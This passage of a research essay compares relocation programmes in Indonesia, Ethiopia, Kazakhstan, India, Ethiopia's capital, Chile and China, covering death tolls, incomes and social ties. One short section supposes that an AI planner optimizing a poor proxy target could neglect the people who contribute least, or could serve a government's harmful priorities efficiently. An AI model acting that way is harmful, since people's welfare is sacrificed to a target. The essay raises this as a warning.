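- Language does not matter. The algorithm might send people to familiar soil where they could not talk to their neighbours.
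- Grouping people from the same district has no effect of its own. In the real villages some grouping seemed to help, but there were signs that too much of it did harm.
- The sites are fixed, so the algorithm can't reject land that would be poor for everyone.

The result also covers only rice. Farmers in badly matched villages made up part of the loss with other crops, so 27 per cent more rice would have raised their incomes by less than that.

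In 1979, the government could probably have avoided some of the worst matches between farmers and settlements by combining the sources that existed. It had little current information on the new settlements and no record of what individual farmers could do, but much of the basic material for the index was already there. The soil data come from a United Nations map that appeared in parts between 1971 and 1981, and the weather records end in 1978. The recruiting agency also collected information on the settlers. But officials had little reason to combine these sources if they thought Javanese farmers would succeed anywhere, so more data alone would not necessarily have changed their decisions.

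The index leaves out much of what Scott meant by local knowledge. It measures how similar two places are and assumes that farmers know the place they came from. All farmers born in the same district get the same score in a given village, whether they grew irrigated rice in a valley or cassava on a hillside. One millimetre on the underlying soil map represents 5 kilometres, so the map can't show which corner of a field floods. The index also doesn't cover pests, which traders are reliable, who will lend after a bad harvest or who already has a claim to the land. The 20 per cent figure therefore reflects only the value of the local knowledge that researchers could infer from maps, and families may have lost more.

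### Did the settlements raise productivity at all?

To judge the programme as a whole, Bazzi and colleagues compared the settled sites with sites the government had chosen but never settled. There were many of these because the government cut the programme sharply when oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s. The unsettled sites were on average further from roads and higher up, so the researchers gave more weight to those that most resembled the settled ones.

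By the early 2000s, the settled places had roughly twice the population density of the others and about 60 per cent more farm output, though the output figure is imprecise. They did not produce significantly more per hectare, and they were no brighter at night. The programme increased the total harvest mainly by putting more people on more land. An official looking only at national rice production could have counted that as a success, although output seems to have grown no faster than the local population.

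Bazzi and colleagues think bad matches may have cancelled out the benefits of the roads, seed and tools. That is plausible, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it. For rice, they are compatible with yields anywhere from 45 per cent lower to 30 per cent higher than on the unsettled sites.

The comparison is also between places, so it does not show whether the settlers were better off than they would have been in Java. In a 1984 government income survey, 71 per cent of respondents said they earned more than before they moved, and 11 per cent said they earned the same. This is believable because many had owned no land in Java, but such a survey can easily miss people who had given up and left. In *Income and employment*, Wicaksono, Akbar and Ahmad (2025) used a sample of 284 to compare people who stayed in the programme with people who left it, and found that the programme's success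 varied among regions.

### The people already living there

Officials chose sites from what they classed as uncleared land reserves. People often already used this land, as they did the "blank spots" on Tanzanian planners' maps. Down to Earth reports that settlements took over indigenous peoples' land without consent or compensation, and that Indonesian forestry and land law made this easy by denying their rights. The group campaigned against the programme. The World Bank, which helped pay for it, rejected such criticism for years, but concluded in a 1994 review that its projects had had "major negative and probably irreversible impacts" on some indigenous groups.

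These people also had the knowledge that the settlers lacked. Yet officials expected them to replace methods that worked with Javanese farming, according to Down to Earth's *Transmigration no end in sight*. If the language results reflect even a little learning from neighbours, the programme was discouraging skills that could have helped its settlers.

The worst failure came later, in Central Kalimantan on the island of Borneo. In 1995, the government began turning a million hectares of peat swamp into rice fields. Contractors stripped and drained the peat, and the Dayak people who held customary rights to the forest lost their livelihoods. The 15,600 families who settled there could grow almost nothing, and many turned to illegal logging or mining. Matching farmers to land would not have saved this project, because rice farmers from any district of Java would have failed there.

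No estimate of the programme's effect on earlier residents is nearly as precise as the rice figures. The evidence consists of reviews, campaigners' reports and local studies. Land Portal's *Land conflicts rooted in flawed design of transmigration* describes one local study, of a dispute between settlers and the indigenous Kutai people over a palm oil project. Village averages can't measure the effect because they combine settlers with earlier residents and omit anyone who was pushed out.

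Bazzi and colleagues also excluded Papua because they doubted the quality of its data. The government officially halted transmigration in 2000 but has recently revived it, according to *From violence to land grabs* (2025), a Jakarta Post opinion article critical of the policy's effects in West Papua. In November 2024, people rallied against the programme in the Papuan city of Sorong.

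## How did relocation campaigns come to kill people on a large scale?

Many people lost land, harvests or income through villagization in Tanzania and transmigration in Indonesia, but nobody has recorded deaths there on the scale of those in Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. From 1984, Ethiopia's government moved farmers from the northern highlands to the south and southwest, and at least 50,000 people died as a result. Between 1929 and 1933, the Soviet government tried to settle Kazakhstan's herders on collective farms while taking their grain and livestock. *The Kazakh Famine of 1930-33* (Cameron 2016) estimates that the resulting famine killed about 1.5 million people, a quarter of the republic's population.

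### Ethiopia: filling quotas during a famine

Ethiopian officials had good reason to expect problems with resettlement. They had resettled 187,000 people between 1974 and 1984. These settlers were supposed to become self-sufficient within three years, but 70,000 still needed food aid in 1984. The state's famine agency, the Relief and Rehabilitation Commission, had stopped the programme in 1983 to review it. In September 1984 it recommended resettling people slowly, on a small scale, and ploughing with oxen instead of tractors. Human Rights Watch's *Resettlement*, a chapter of its 1991 study of Ethiopia's wars and famines, describes what happened next.

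Two months after the review, with the famine now in world news, the government announced it would move 1.5 million people. It moved about 600,000 in three phases: November 1984 to May 1985, October 1985 to January 1986, and November 1987 to March 1988. Other counts are higher. Cultural Survival's *Resettlement and Villagization: Tools of Militarization in SW Ethiopia* (1987) gives 800,000 by March 1986.

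Every northern district had a quota of settlers. Some people volunteered because they were starving, and a settler named Yimam said they would have stayed if they could have lasted until the main harvest. Officials filled the remaining places by withholding food aid, or by detaining people who owed taxes or had quarrelled with the head of the local peasant association. Party workers called this *bego teseno*, coercion for someone's own good. Where rebels were active, soldiers used force. In February 1988, people came to the town of Korem for rations officials had promised, and soldiers shot 20 of them dead and took 3,000 away.

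The quotas also distorted the choice of settlers, because officials could meet them without moving the people in most danger. In the province of Wollo, 56 per cent of the settlers in 1984–85 came from two districts that officials could easily reach, although the drought there had been short. The remote districts of Wag and Lasta suffered much worse famine but supplied only 13 per cent.

Settlers waited in guarded transit camps and then travelled by lorry or in unpressurized aircraft, which killed some of them. Officials had chosen most of the sites within three weeks of the launch, without surveying the soil or water supply. Mengistu Haile Mariam, the country's military ruler, picked one of the deadliest, Metekel, during a helicopter tour. Country Studies reports that thousands of settlers died of malaria and sleeping sickness. Most of the large sites were collective farms with tractors,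 contrary to the review's advice, and by 1988 many still depended on famine relief.

### How researchers estimated the Ethiopian deaths

Many of the settlers came from a famine, so some would have died even if they had stayed. To estimate how many deaths resettlement caused, Human Rights Watch compared death rates:

deaths caused = people moved × (death rate after moving − death rate if they had stayed)

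The settlers were mostly adults in their prime, who would normally die at a rate of no more than 17.5 per thousand a year. The commission's own records, which leave out deaths in transit camps and on the journey, show first-year death rates from 34 per thousand in Gonder to 110 in Gojjam. At Pawe, in Gojjam, the death rate in the first four weeks of registration was equivalent to 332 per thousand a year.

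A survey by the demographer Asmerom Kidane included deaths in transit and found death rates of 123 per thousand among new arrivals and 115 per thousand among people who had been in the settlements for months. Kidane blamed the famine, though Human Rights Watch believes political pressure forced him to. Settlers from areas without famine died at similar rates, so resettlement is the more likely cause.

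Human Rights Watch estimated a death rate among settlers of 100 to 115 per thousand, about six times normal, compared with about three and a half times normal in the famine areas. This implied 14,000 additional deaths among settlers from famine areas and 31,000 among the rest. It then added 5,000 deaths among the 100,000 or more people who escaped and went home, a guess set well below the one in five suggested by interviews with refugees in Sudan. The total is about 50,000, using the lowest plausible figure at each step. Middle estimates would raise it by more than half, and the highest would more than double it.

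Cultural Survival estimated in 1985 that between 50,000 and 100,000 settlers might already have died. It relied on interviews with people who had escaped to Sudan, whose experience may not have been typical, and it counted all deaths, including those that famine would have caused anyway. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) put the toll at 100,000. Tufts University's *Ethiopia*, a summary of mass killings under Mengistu, gives 50,000, but it takes this figure largely from the Human Rights Watch calculation, so it is not independent confirmation.

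None of these figures includes people who died in the north because resettlement took their food. Wollo needed about 35,000 tonnes of grain a month in mid-1985, and the commission sent 8,630. It sent only 1,535 a month over the next four months, during the second phase of resettlement. Fear also kept people away from relief. After soldiers seized 600 people at Korem in October 1985, at least 12,000 others fled the shelter there for the hills.

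The concurrent villagization programme involved more than twenty times as many people as resettlement. Some of them died too, but no source reports a comparable death toll. A death rate of 100 per thousand would have killed more than a million villagers in a year, and observers would almost certainly have noticed. Distance probably explains much of the difference, since villagers could still work land they knew, while resettled families arrived with no harvest of their own.

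### Kazakhstan: taking grain from people who grew none

Many Kazakhs moved with their herds because water was scarce and good soil in one year might be poor the next, Cameron explains in an interview with Commons (2024). Pianciola (2004), in *Famine in the steppe*, shows that the herders ate a great deal of grain and bought most of it from farmers. In the Irgiz district they bought 89 per cent of what they ate. Grain is a much cheaper source of calories than meat, so a family could live on a small herd as long as it could trade.

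The state began to break up this economy in 1928, when it set out to confiscate the herds of about 700 rich owners. Poorer families looked after many of those animals in return for the milk and wool, so they lost their livelihood too. Officials also imposed heavy taxes and fines on families who were not rich, including 17,000 in the Semipalatinsk region alone. So many herders had to sell animals at once that the price of a horse fell to a tenth of normal. Pianciola calculates that at the lowest price a family would have had to sell 16 horses to buy a year's grain, but most families in the region had fewer than 15 animals of any kind.

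In January 1930, under Stalin's First Five-Year Plan, the Communist Party decided to settle 554,000 of the republic's 566,000 nomadic households. The planners wanted to turn pasture into grain fields and herders into farm and factory workers. They set aside no specific funds for this, and expected higher taxes on the herders to cover about two fifths of the cost. By the end of the year, builders had completed less than 15 per cent of the planned housing and other buildings. In December 1931, when hunger was already widespread, the republic's leaders secretly decided to finish settling the nomads by the end of 1932. Only 13 per cent of the settlement sites had enough land and water, according to one historian whom Pianciola cites.

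The demand for food did even more damage. Officials set grain quotas for herders who grew little or none, so the herders had to trade animals for grain to meet them. In 1930 officials in the Balkhash district collected 66 tons more than their quota of 410 tons, and the district's herds shrank by 35 per cent. That September, a Kazakh party official named Roshal asked the leadership in Moscow not to raise the republic's quota. Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's closest allies, replied "Another tragedy", and the next day the leadership raised the quota by about 50,000 tons.

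The meat quotas were just as detached from conditions on the steppe, as Pianciola's figures show.

| Year | Livestock in June (millions) | Meat requisitions (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 35.8 | 233 (for 1928–29) |
| 1930 | 20.4 | 228 |
| 1931 | 8.8 | 474 |
| 1932 | 5.3 | 90 |
| 1933 | 5.0 | 41 |

The state doubled its requisitions of Kazakh livestock in 1931, when the herds were a quarter of their 1929 size. Peasants elsewhere in the Soviet Union had slaughtered their own animals during collectivization, so the state used Kazakh livestock to feed Moscow, Leningrad and the army. Pianciola (2019) argues in *Nomads and the State in Soviet Kazakhstan* that the requisitions turned hunger into a catastrophic famine.

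Most Western scholars put the deaths at about 1.5 million. Cameron estimates that 1.3 million of the dead were Kazakhs, more than a third of all Kazakhs. Some scholars in Kazakhstan put Kazakh deaths as high as 2.5 million. The estimates vary partly because more than 1.1 million people left the republic between 1931 and 1933, and some of them died after leaving, so the fall in population does not show how many died. Becker and Li, in *Long Shadows*, think the chaos makes a precise figure impossible.

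### What historians disagree about

Evidence from the Soviet archives has made leaders' ignorance a much weaker explanation for the famine than it once was. Cameron's review of the research reports that Stalin knew of the Kazakhs' suffering at several points and made no concessions until September 1932. The American historian Martha Brill Olcott, writing in 1981 without access to the archives, thought the famine was largely a miscalculation by leaders who did not understand herding.

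Historians who have used the archives still disagree about which policy did the most harm. Matthew Payne stresses forced settlement, while Pianciola stresses the grain quotas. The timing favours Pianciola, because herds had fallen by three quarters by the middle of 1931, but officials had settled only about 70,000 families even by the end of 1933. Forced settlement still caused some of the deaths, because officials crowded people and animals together at sites without enough water, where disease spread. The famine may also have caused settlement. The title of Ohayon (2012), *La famine kazakhe*, calls the famine the origin of settlement, and herders who had lost their animals could no longer live as nomads.

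Pianciola also explains why the burden fell on herders. A district official who took seed grain from Russian peasants would have no harvest the following year, and could lose his job for missing the next quota. If he taxed the herders instead, he protected the seed and gained draft animals for the collective farms. Ruined herders might then leave and become another district's problem. Pianciola calls this the "redistribution of damage". Local prejudice made it worse, but he thinks the incentives would have led officials to target herders anyway.

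### Which conditions made the campaigns deadly?

Tanzania's programme shared some features with the two deadly campaigns, which helps to show which ones mattered most.

| Condition | Ethiopian resettlement | Kazakhstan | Tanzanian villagization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | settlers from each district | grain, meat and settled households | all rural people in villages by 1976 |
| Speed | most sites chosen in three weeks | settlement due by the end of 1932 | most moves in about two years |
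| Food supply | settlers depended on state rations | herders lost their animals and their trade in grain | many families kept farming their old land |
| Response to bad news | the government expelled a critical charity | the party dismissed a critical official | villagers could sometimes get decisions reversed |
| Exit | armed guards at the camps | many fled, usually without animals | officials destroyed homes, but old fields were nearby |

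The campaigns differed most clearly in whether people kept their own source of food. Ethiopian settlers and Kazakh herders lost theirs before they had another, so any failure by the state could kill them. This fits the death rate at Pawe, which was highest in the first weeks and then fell. Tanzanians also went hungry in the mid-1970s, but many still had fields of their own. Quotas and speed can't explain the difference in deaths by themselves, because Tanzania had both.

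Punishing people who reported problems made it harder to correct mistakes. Ethiopia expelled MSF after it publicized the seizures at Korem, and the other relief agencies stopped criticizing the programme in public. When a United Nations food monitor reported that soldiers had orders to shoot settlers who ran away, officials took investigators on a guided tour of other camps. In Kazakhstan, Zeinulla Toregozhin, a deputy commissar for supplies, lost his post in August 1931 after criticizing the livestock requisitions. Filipp Goloshchekin, who led the party there, reported in 1932 that 230,000 families had settled, more than three times the number investigators later found.

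Accurate reports did reach people in power, so better information would have saved lives only if someone with authority had wanted to use it. A government commission had documented the abuses in Semipalatinsk in 1928, but requisitions continued. Moscow did remove Goloshchekin in January 1933, but Pianciola thinks it did so because the republic's economy had collapsed, not because so many people had died.

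Leaving helped only if people had somewhere to go. In Ethiopia, camp militias beat settlers who tried to escape. Cultural Survival's interviewees described monthly rations of 15 kilograms of grain per adult, compared with a standard famine ration of 20 kilograms of mixed food. More than a million people got out of Kazakhstan, but they often found hunger and hostility elsewhere. Authorities in Western Siberia gave grain only to Kazakhs who agreed to go back. Robert Eiche, the party leader there, acknowledged in a letter that sending them home would "entail more victims".

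The comparison cannot show how much each condition contributed, because the conditions tend to occur together. A state willing to put guards around a camp, for example, is also likely to punish its critics.

### Did the planners care whether people lived?

Many accounts of Ethiopia describe resettlement as a weapon of war. The introduction to the Human Rights Watch study lists forced relocation, cutting off food and bombing marketplaces among the government's methods of fighting rebels. Hailu Kelela, a settler from Tigray, recalled guards saying they would break everyone in his district because it supported the rebels. Settlements were also common in western areas where other rebel groups operated, and Cultural Survival found that officials had armed some settlers as militias.

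Military aims only partly explain the programme. Country Studies objects that the military explanation overlooks the strength of the Tigrayan rebels. Human Rights Watch itself notes that officials rushing to fill quotas took more people from accessible areas and fewer from the rebel north. Officials chose the resettlement sites so hastily that many were probably of limited military use, and the programme increased local support for the rebels. The war probably helps explain why the government used so much force and accepted so many deaths, while the quotas explain much about whom it took and where it sent them.

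Moscow's aims in Kazakhstan were grain, industrial growth and control. Payne considers the famine a genocide. Pianciola argues that Moscow did not set out to kill Kazakhs, but accepted their deaths as a consequence of pursuing its goals. According to Cameron, the main Western researchers all agree that Moscow tried to use the famine to bring Kazakhs under Soviet rule.

These motives weaken the comparison with a well-meant AI planner that optimizes a poor proxy. The two cases are better evidence about an AI planner working for a government with priorities other than people's welfare. Such a system could pursue those priorities more efficiently than Soviet or Ethiopian officials did.

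The redistribution of damage is more relevant to a well-meaning planner because it can happen without anyone wanting people to die. A planner that has to meet a target that doesn't depend on who survives can save resources by neglecting the people who contribute least. Officials in Kazakhstan even diverted aid this way, giving money, grain and seed meant for newly settled herders to established farmers because they reasoned that the farmers would make better use of them.

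## Do people who are moved end up worse off?

The campaigns in Ethiopia and Kazakhstan cut people off from their food. Many other programmes gave people a better house than the one they left, but one further from their work and relatives. Researchers have followed people through such programmes in India, Ethiopia, Chile and China. Their findings differ, largely because they used different comparison groups, measured different outcomes and waited different lengths of time before measuring them.

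### Better houses, weaker ties

A lottery in Ahmedabad, in western India, gives the cleanest comparison. In 1987 the Self Employed Women's Association, a trade union for poor women, offered cheap houses to members who rolled cigarettes called *beedis* at home. All 497 eligible women entered, and a union leader drew 110 names from a bowl. The city's development authority finished the houses six years later, on vacant land 7.5 miles from the centre. Winners paid less than half the average rent that losers paid. For *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?* (2016), Barnhardt, Field and Pande surveyed 443 of the women, or their relatives, in 2007, fourteen years after the winners got their houses.

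The lottery did improve housing. Winners were more likely than losers to have solid walls, a durable roof and a private toilet. But by 2007 only 34 per cent of winners lived in the new houses. Another 34 per cent had never moved in, and 32 per cent had moved in and left. Some winners recovered part of their house's value by letting or selling it illegally. Among winners who had left and gave a reason, 76 per cent named some form of isolation. One woman's husband had kept his job in the old neighbourhood, an hour away by bicycle, and sometimes fell ill from exhaustion.

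Winning did not make families richer. Household income averaged Rs 4,205 a month among the losers and Rs 293 less among the winners, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error makes a gain above about 8 per cent unlikely but allows for a loss of up to about 22 per cent. The winners' children did not get more schooling either.

These figures cover all the winners, including those who never moved in. Leaving them out would spoil the lottery, because women who chose to move probably differed from women who did not. But including them dilutes the effect on those who did move. For example, 93 per cent of losers knew someone they could borrow from or lend to, and winners were 9 percentage points less likely to. Winning raised the share of families who ever lived in the new houses by 60 points. If it made no difference to the rest, then:

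effect on families who moved because they won = 9 ÷ 0.60 = 15 percentage points

The money involved was small. After an earthquake, riots and an epidemic, losers received Rs 71 on average from friends and relatives, less than two days' pay for rolling beedis, while winners received nothing. Some new ties also formed on the outskirts. About 38 per cent of winners, twice the share of losers, reported that their neighbours had recently worked together to solve a common problem.

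The Ahmedabad women had volunteered, and they could leave. Barnhardt and colleagues think that families who fared badly after the move left fairly quickly, which may be why the averages show so little harm. The same move could have hurt people more if they couldn't go back.

People in Addis Ababa had no such choice. In 2017 and 2018 the city government demolished several central slums, giving residents little or no notice. It offered most tenants of government-owned housing either a subsidized flat or another government-owned house, usually further out, and left most private renters to find their own housing. *No Place Like Home?* (Bryan, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the number evicted at over 40,000 households in one passage and at least 37,968 individuals in another. The second figure is the paper's own estimate from site maps and the 2007 census. Households there averaged more than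 four members, so the two figures are far apart and the true number is uncertain.

The uncertainty about the total does not affect their main comparison, between households that had lived just inside the boundary of a clearance site and those just outside it. A 2016 survey had recorded where about 30,000 households lived. In 2021 the researchers interviewed 89 per cent of the roughly 5,000 they looked for. As a check, they repeated the comparison at sites the government had planned to clear but never did, and found few differences there. The next table shows the effects of eviction three to four years later.

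| Outcome | Effect of eviction |
|---|---|
| Housing quality | +0.52 SD |
| Cleanliness and quiet of the neighbourhood | +0.51 SD |
| Access to schools, hospitals and other public services | −0.48 SD |
| Social networks | −0.55 SD |
| Share of working-age household members in work | +6.6 percentage points |
| Earnings per household member | +244 birr (about 25%) |
| Rent or mortgage payments per household member | +202 birr |
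| Transport costs per household member | +25 birr |
| Life satisfaction | no significant change |

The social loss was mostly in the quality of people's relationships. Evictees were lonelier, less satisfied with their social ties and less able to rely on neighbours for help. They reported about two fewer people in their networks, from a base of 15, but that difference could be due to chance. Their contacts for finding work and borrowing money were less affected. People can keep up those contacts by telephone, and a job tip may come from someone they rarely see.

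Higher housing and transport costs took up all but 17 of the 244 birr in extra earnings, and households did not spend significantly more on food or anything else. Bryan and colleagues take the higher earnings as evidence that people can find work from the edge of the city. That is probably right, but some people may have worked more because they had lost a home that cost them almost nothing. Men with jobs worked about 49 hours a week after eviction, compared with 45 among those who stayed. For families paying off a mortgage on a flat, though, part of the extra housing cost was a form of saving.

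A city government that looked only at housing and earnings would consider this programme a clear success, even though evictees were no more satisfied with their lives. The averages also obscure differences between groups. People who had owned their homes in the slum lost the most socially, almost a full standard deviation, while private renters lost less than average. Both groups were small, so these figures are rough.

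Eviction may not explain why evictees reported more crime than people who stayed. Thirty per cent of those who stayed reported serious crime in their neighbourhood, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among evictees. A gap of similar size also appeared at the sites that the government never cleared, where eviction cannot have caused it.

### Keeping neighbours together

Addis Ababa's method of allocating homes made the social loss worse. The city assigned flats at random and allocated other government-owned houses through its bureaucracy, without keeping neighbours together. Largely by chance, some evictees ended up near many of their old neighbours and others near none.

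This let Bryan and colleagues estimate how much old neighbours mattered. They looked at evictees from government-owned housing and counted what share of their evicted neighbours now lived within 1 kilometre. Going from none to all of them raised the quality of a household's social network by 1.19 SD. Their figures imply that the average household had about 16 per cent of its old neighbours nearby, and that eviction lowered its network quality by 0.585 SD. The share needed to cancel the loss is therefore:

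0.16 + (0.585 ÷ 1.194) ≈ 0.65

The study itself puts the threshold at half. Its second estimate of the loss for these households, 0.47 SD, would put the threshold at about 55 per cent. So a city would need to keep between half and two thirds of neighbours together to avoid the loss.

If everyone had moved together, social networks would have improved by an estimated 0.42 standard deviations, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.4 to a gain of about 1.3. This is an extrapolation, because the average evictee had far fewer old neighbours nearby, and it assumes that each extra neighbour helps as much as the last. The benefit was clearest for the number of people in a household's network. The estimates for loneliness and help from neighbours were too imprecise to show a benefit.

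Even so, the finding is useful because it points to an inexpensive remedy. The city had to assign every family a home anyway, so assigning neighbours to the same estate would have cost little more. Evidence from Ahmedabad is consistent with the finding. Winners there moved one by one into a colony of strangers, where their immediate neighbours were 8 percentage points less likely to be from the same caste.

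### Moving compared with rebuilding on the same site

Comparing people who moved with people who stayed in slums leaves out on-site upgrading, which means improving housing and services where people already live. Chile's military government used both upgrading and relocation in one programme between 1979 and 1984. It made 40,000 to 50,000 slum families in Santiago, about 5 per cent of the city's population, owners of small houses or flats with water, sewage and electricity. About a third of the families got homes on or very near their original site, and the government moved the rest to new estates, mostly on the outskirts.

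Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera (2026), in *Sent Away*, compared the children in these two groups about 40 years later. Children whose families had to move completed 0.62 fewer years of schooling and earned 10.2 per cent less as adults than children who got a new home on site. They were also more likely to work informally and to live in poorer areas.

The two groups of slums differed from the start. Officials tended to clear slums that would be hard to rebuild, such as crowded settlements or those on flood-prone riverbanks. At Las Palmeras, they had planned to build on site, but found there was not enough room to give each family a plot of the minimum size. In late 1983 they moved the residents to the edge of the municipality, and the old slum became a park.

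An earlier and more detailed draft, Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera's *Sent Away* (2025), explains how the researchers dealt with this. They used each slum's density, height, slope, flood risk and local level of schooling to estimate how likely officials were to clear it. They then compared children who were moved with children who were not, within the same municipality and among slums with similar chances of clearance. On most measures, the families in the two groups had looked much alike before the programme. Officials may also have acted on something the researchers could not see, such as a slum's political loyalties. To check for this, the researchers used a 1980 list of officials' plans for each slum, since about a fifth of the slums due for upgrading were eventually cleared. This check gave a very similar estimate of lost earnings.

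Missing records are another concern, because the researchers could trace only about 58 per cent of the programme's children. They found a slightly higher share of the children who moved than of those who did not, so they dropped the lowest earners among the movers until the two tracing rates matched, and the estimates were still negative.

The draft's main estimates, 0.65 fewer years of schooling and 10.4 per cent lower earnings, are close to the later ones. In the draft, children who moved were about as likely as those who stayed to have a job in adulthood, but less likely to have one with a contract. They were also 39 per cent less likely to attend a five-year college. The loss of earnings was largest for children who were under 13 when the programme reached them, and small for teenagers.

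Over a working life, the lost earnings add up to more than the house cost. Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera calculated the present value of these losses, discounting later earnings by 4 per cent a year. The average child who moved had lost US$10,202 by the age of 40 and US$18,965 by the age of 60, while the average house cost about US$10,500. They traced about 2.4 children per family, so the loss per family was roughly US$46,000, more than four times the cost of the house. Families rehoused on site got a similar house without this loss.

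Location seems to explain much of the difference. Compared with families rehoused on site, those who moved ended up almost 8 kilometres further from their old slum and about 3 kilometres further from the centre. They lived on larger estates in areas with 19 per cent higher unemployment. Changes in the children's surroundings account for about 65 per cent of the earnings gap:

- 32 points come from larger estates and lower home values.
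- 22.5 points come from distance, both from the old slum and from the city centre.
- 10 points come from splitting up slum communities.

The breakdown is rough because remote estates also tended to be large and cheap. But its last item supports the finding about neighbours in Addis Ababa. The Chilean government sent people to whichever estates had room, so it sometimes split a slum between several estates. Children who moved with their whole slum later earned more than children whose slum was split.

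New metro lines that Santiago opened from 2010 onwards repaired some of the damage decades later. Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera compared people whose families had been assigned to estates within 2 kilometres of a new station with people from estates 2 to 5 kilometres away. A nearby station reduced the earnings loss by 20 to 40 per cent over the following ten years. This was probably mainly because formal jobs came to the area, since the people who benefited tended to commute shorter distances. The average person was 35 when the station opened, too late to recover lost schooling.

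The adults who moved also died sooner. *Segregation and Death* (Rojas Ampuero, 2024) found that their yearly death rate was 30 per cent higher than that of adults rehoused on site, and that the gap stayed about the same for 35 years. Women who moved were more likely to die of illnesses such as heart disease or cancer, and men who moved were more likely to die of violence, other external causes or the effects of smoking.

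More recent Chilean evidence also favours upgrading. Gertler, Gonzalez-Navarro and colleagues (2025) found in *In-situ Upgrading or Population Relocation?* that only upgrading produced lasting improvements in residents' housing and social and economic position. Upgrading also reduced crime in nearby neighbourhoods and cost about a third less per household than relocation. But a government can't upgrade every slum. Building permanent houses on a riverbank that floods, for example, may be worse than moving people. The Santiago results apply only to slums where officials could realistically have done either.

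### Why Santiago and Addis Ababa do not contradict each other

Earnings fell in Santiago and rose in Addis Ababa, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies addressed different questions.

| | Santiago | Addis Ababa |
|---|---|---|
| People who moved are compared with | families who got a similar new home on site | families who stayed in old slum housing |
| Whose earnings | people who were children at the time | all members of the household |
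| Time since the move | roughly 25 to 40 years | 3 to 4 years |

The first difference alone could explain the results. Suppose people who grow up in a slum later earn 100 on average. Those whose families move to the outskirts earn 105, and those who get a new home on site earn 117. A study like the one in Addis Ababa would find that moving raised earnings by 5 per cent. A study like the one in Santiago would find that it lowered them by 10 per cent. Both would be right, and the best policy would be to rebuild on site.

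These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for either city. Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera had no records of families who stayed in unimproved slums, so they can't tell whether the children who moved did worse than they would have done with no programme. Some of the gap may come from gains by the children who stayed, because nearby slum clearance made room for parks and raised land values in some areas. In Addis Ababa, some plans included new housing on the cleared land for the people evicted, but the city had not built it by 2021, so the study can't show whether people would have done better in that housing.

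The timing of a study could matter just as much. In the mid-1980s, researchers in Santiago surveyed 592 families who had moved. The families reported that their homes were better than before, but that jobs, transport, schools and health care were harder to reach. In 2021, evictees in Addis Ababa gave similar answers about their homes and public services. In Santiago, the damage to the children's earnings became measurable only when they grew up, and the youngest children evicted in Addis Ababa will not be adults until the mid-2030s.

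Two housing lotteries suggest that moving does not by itself damage children's schooling, and that much depends on what the new neighbourhood offers, although the families in both had applied for the homes. Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera cite Agness and Getahun's (2024) study of an Ethiopian lottery, in which winners' children were 10.5 per cent more likely to complete secondary school, even though the new flats were further from the city centre. They also cite a Colombian lottery that moved families to areas with better schools, where children became 17 per cent more likely to finish high school.

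### Jobs and income in China

China's recent relocation programme, which was officially voluntary, gives the strongest case for moving people. Between 2016 and 2020, the government moved over 9.6 million poor people out of areas that were remote, short of land and water, or prone to disasters, and built about 35,000 new settlements for them. *Women as breadwinners* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme cost about 600 billion yuan, or some 62,500 yuan per person.

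Zhang, Xie and Zheng (2023), in *Across a few prohibitive miles*, used government records on poor people in one county and found that relocation raised participants' income by 9.61 per cent, mainly through wages. They argue that some villagers were better suited to other work than to farming, but could not get it until a short move brought them near a town.

The same argument implies that people who were better at farming may have gained less or even lost. One county also can't represent the roughly 1,400 that took part. Higher income doesn't necessarily mean a higher standard of living either, since in Addis Ababa new costs absorbed almost all of the increase in income.

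Ding and colleagues studied a wider area and found that relocation mainly helped women into work. They used surveys of about 2,000 households in eight provinces, which recorded people's jobs from 2011 to 2021. Every household in the sample was due to move, but in different years, so the researchers could compare women who had already moved with women from the same small village who were still waiting.

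The size of the estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison used. Only 6.6 per cent of the women worked off the farm in 2011, rising to 43.4 per cent by 2021. In a simple before-and-after comparison, some of that rise of nearly 37 percentage points would count as an effect of the programme, even though much of it would have happened anyway as rural China changed. Women who had moved were 5.9 percentage points more likely to work off the farm than women still waiting to move, which is still a sizeable effect given that only about 16 per cent of those waiting did so.

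The gain after relocation came from more women taking jobs. Relocation did not raise the wages of women who had jobs, and it had no clear effect on men's work. Ding and colleagues suggest that better housing saved women time. Families who moved were more likely to have tap water, washing machines and electric cookers, and women spent less time on shopping, cooking and collecting firewood. The effect on employment was stronger among married women and those with children at home, who had more housework to do.

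Friends and relatives also helped more women find work after the move, in contrast to the isolation in Ahmedabad and Addis Ababa. Many families may have kept some of their old neighbours nearby, because Chinese officials chose whole small villages for relocation and about 79 per cent of the surveyed families moved to government-built settlements. This could explain the difference, but the study did not test it.

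It is too early to know how long these gains will last. The survey data end in 2021, about a year after the last families moved. By then every household in the sample had relocated, so researchers could no longer compare them with households still waiting to move. To measure later effects, they will need another comparison group, such as similar villages that were never part of the programme.

### Effects on children in an earlier Chinese scheme

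An older and much smaller scheme gives some reason for concern about the children. In 1994 officials in Boshan, a district of Shandong province, invited 3,136 people from 19 mountain villages to move to villages near the town, and about 77 per cent went. The officials helped parents find jobs in local factories, the kind of opportunity the later programme also tried to provide.

In *The long-run effects of poverty alleviation resettlement on child development*, Zhan, Zhang and Lu (2020) surveyed 179 people in 2019 who had been children at the time of the resettlement. Some came from the resettled villages and others from 17 similar villages nearby. Girls from the resettled villages were less likely to take the high school entrance exam (47 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in the other villages) and earned less as adults. Boys' education changed little, but they also earned less.

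Zhan and colleagues suggest that the new factory jobs, which raised family income in the 1990s, were part of the reason the children earned less twenty years later. Mountain villages offered little work for a teenage girl, and high school charged fees. Once factories were close to home, parents had more reason to send a daughter to work as soon as her compulsory schooling ended. The children who took these jobs learned skills that suited the local industry, and those skills lost value when the economy changed.

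The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The survey reached only 86 women and relied on memories of events 25 years earlier. The girls may also have been behind before they moved. In 1994, 54 per cent of girls in the resettled villages were enrolled in school, compared with 68 per cent in the other villages. That gap could be due to chance in such a small sample, but it is nearly as large as the later gap in taking the exam.

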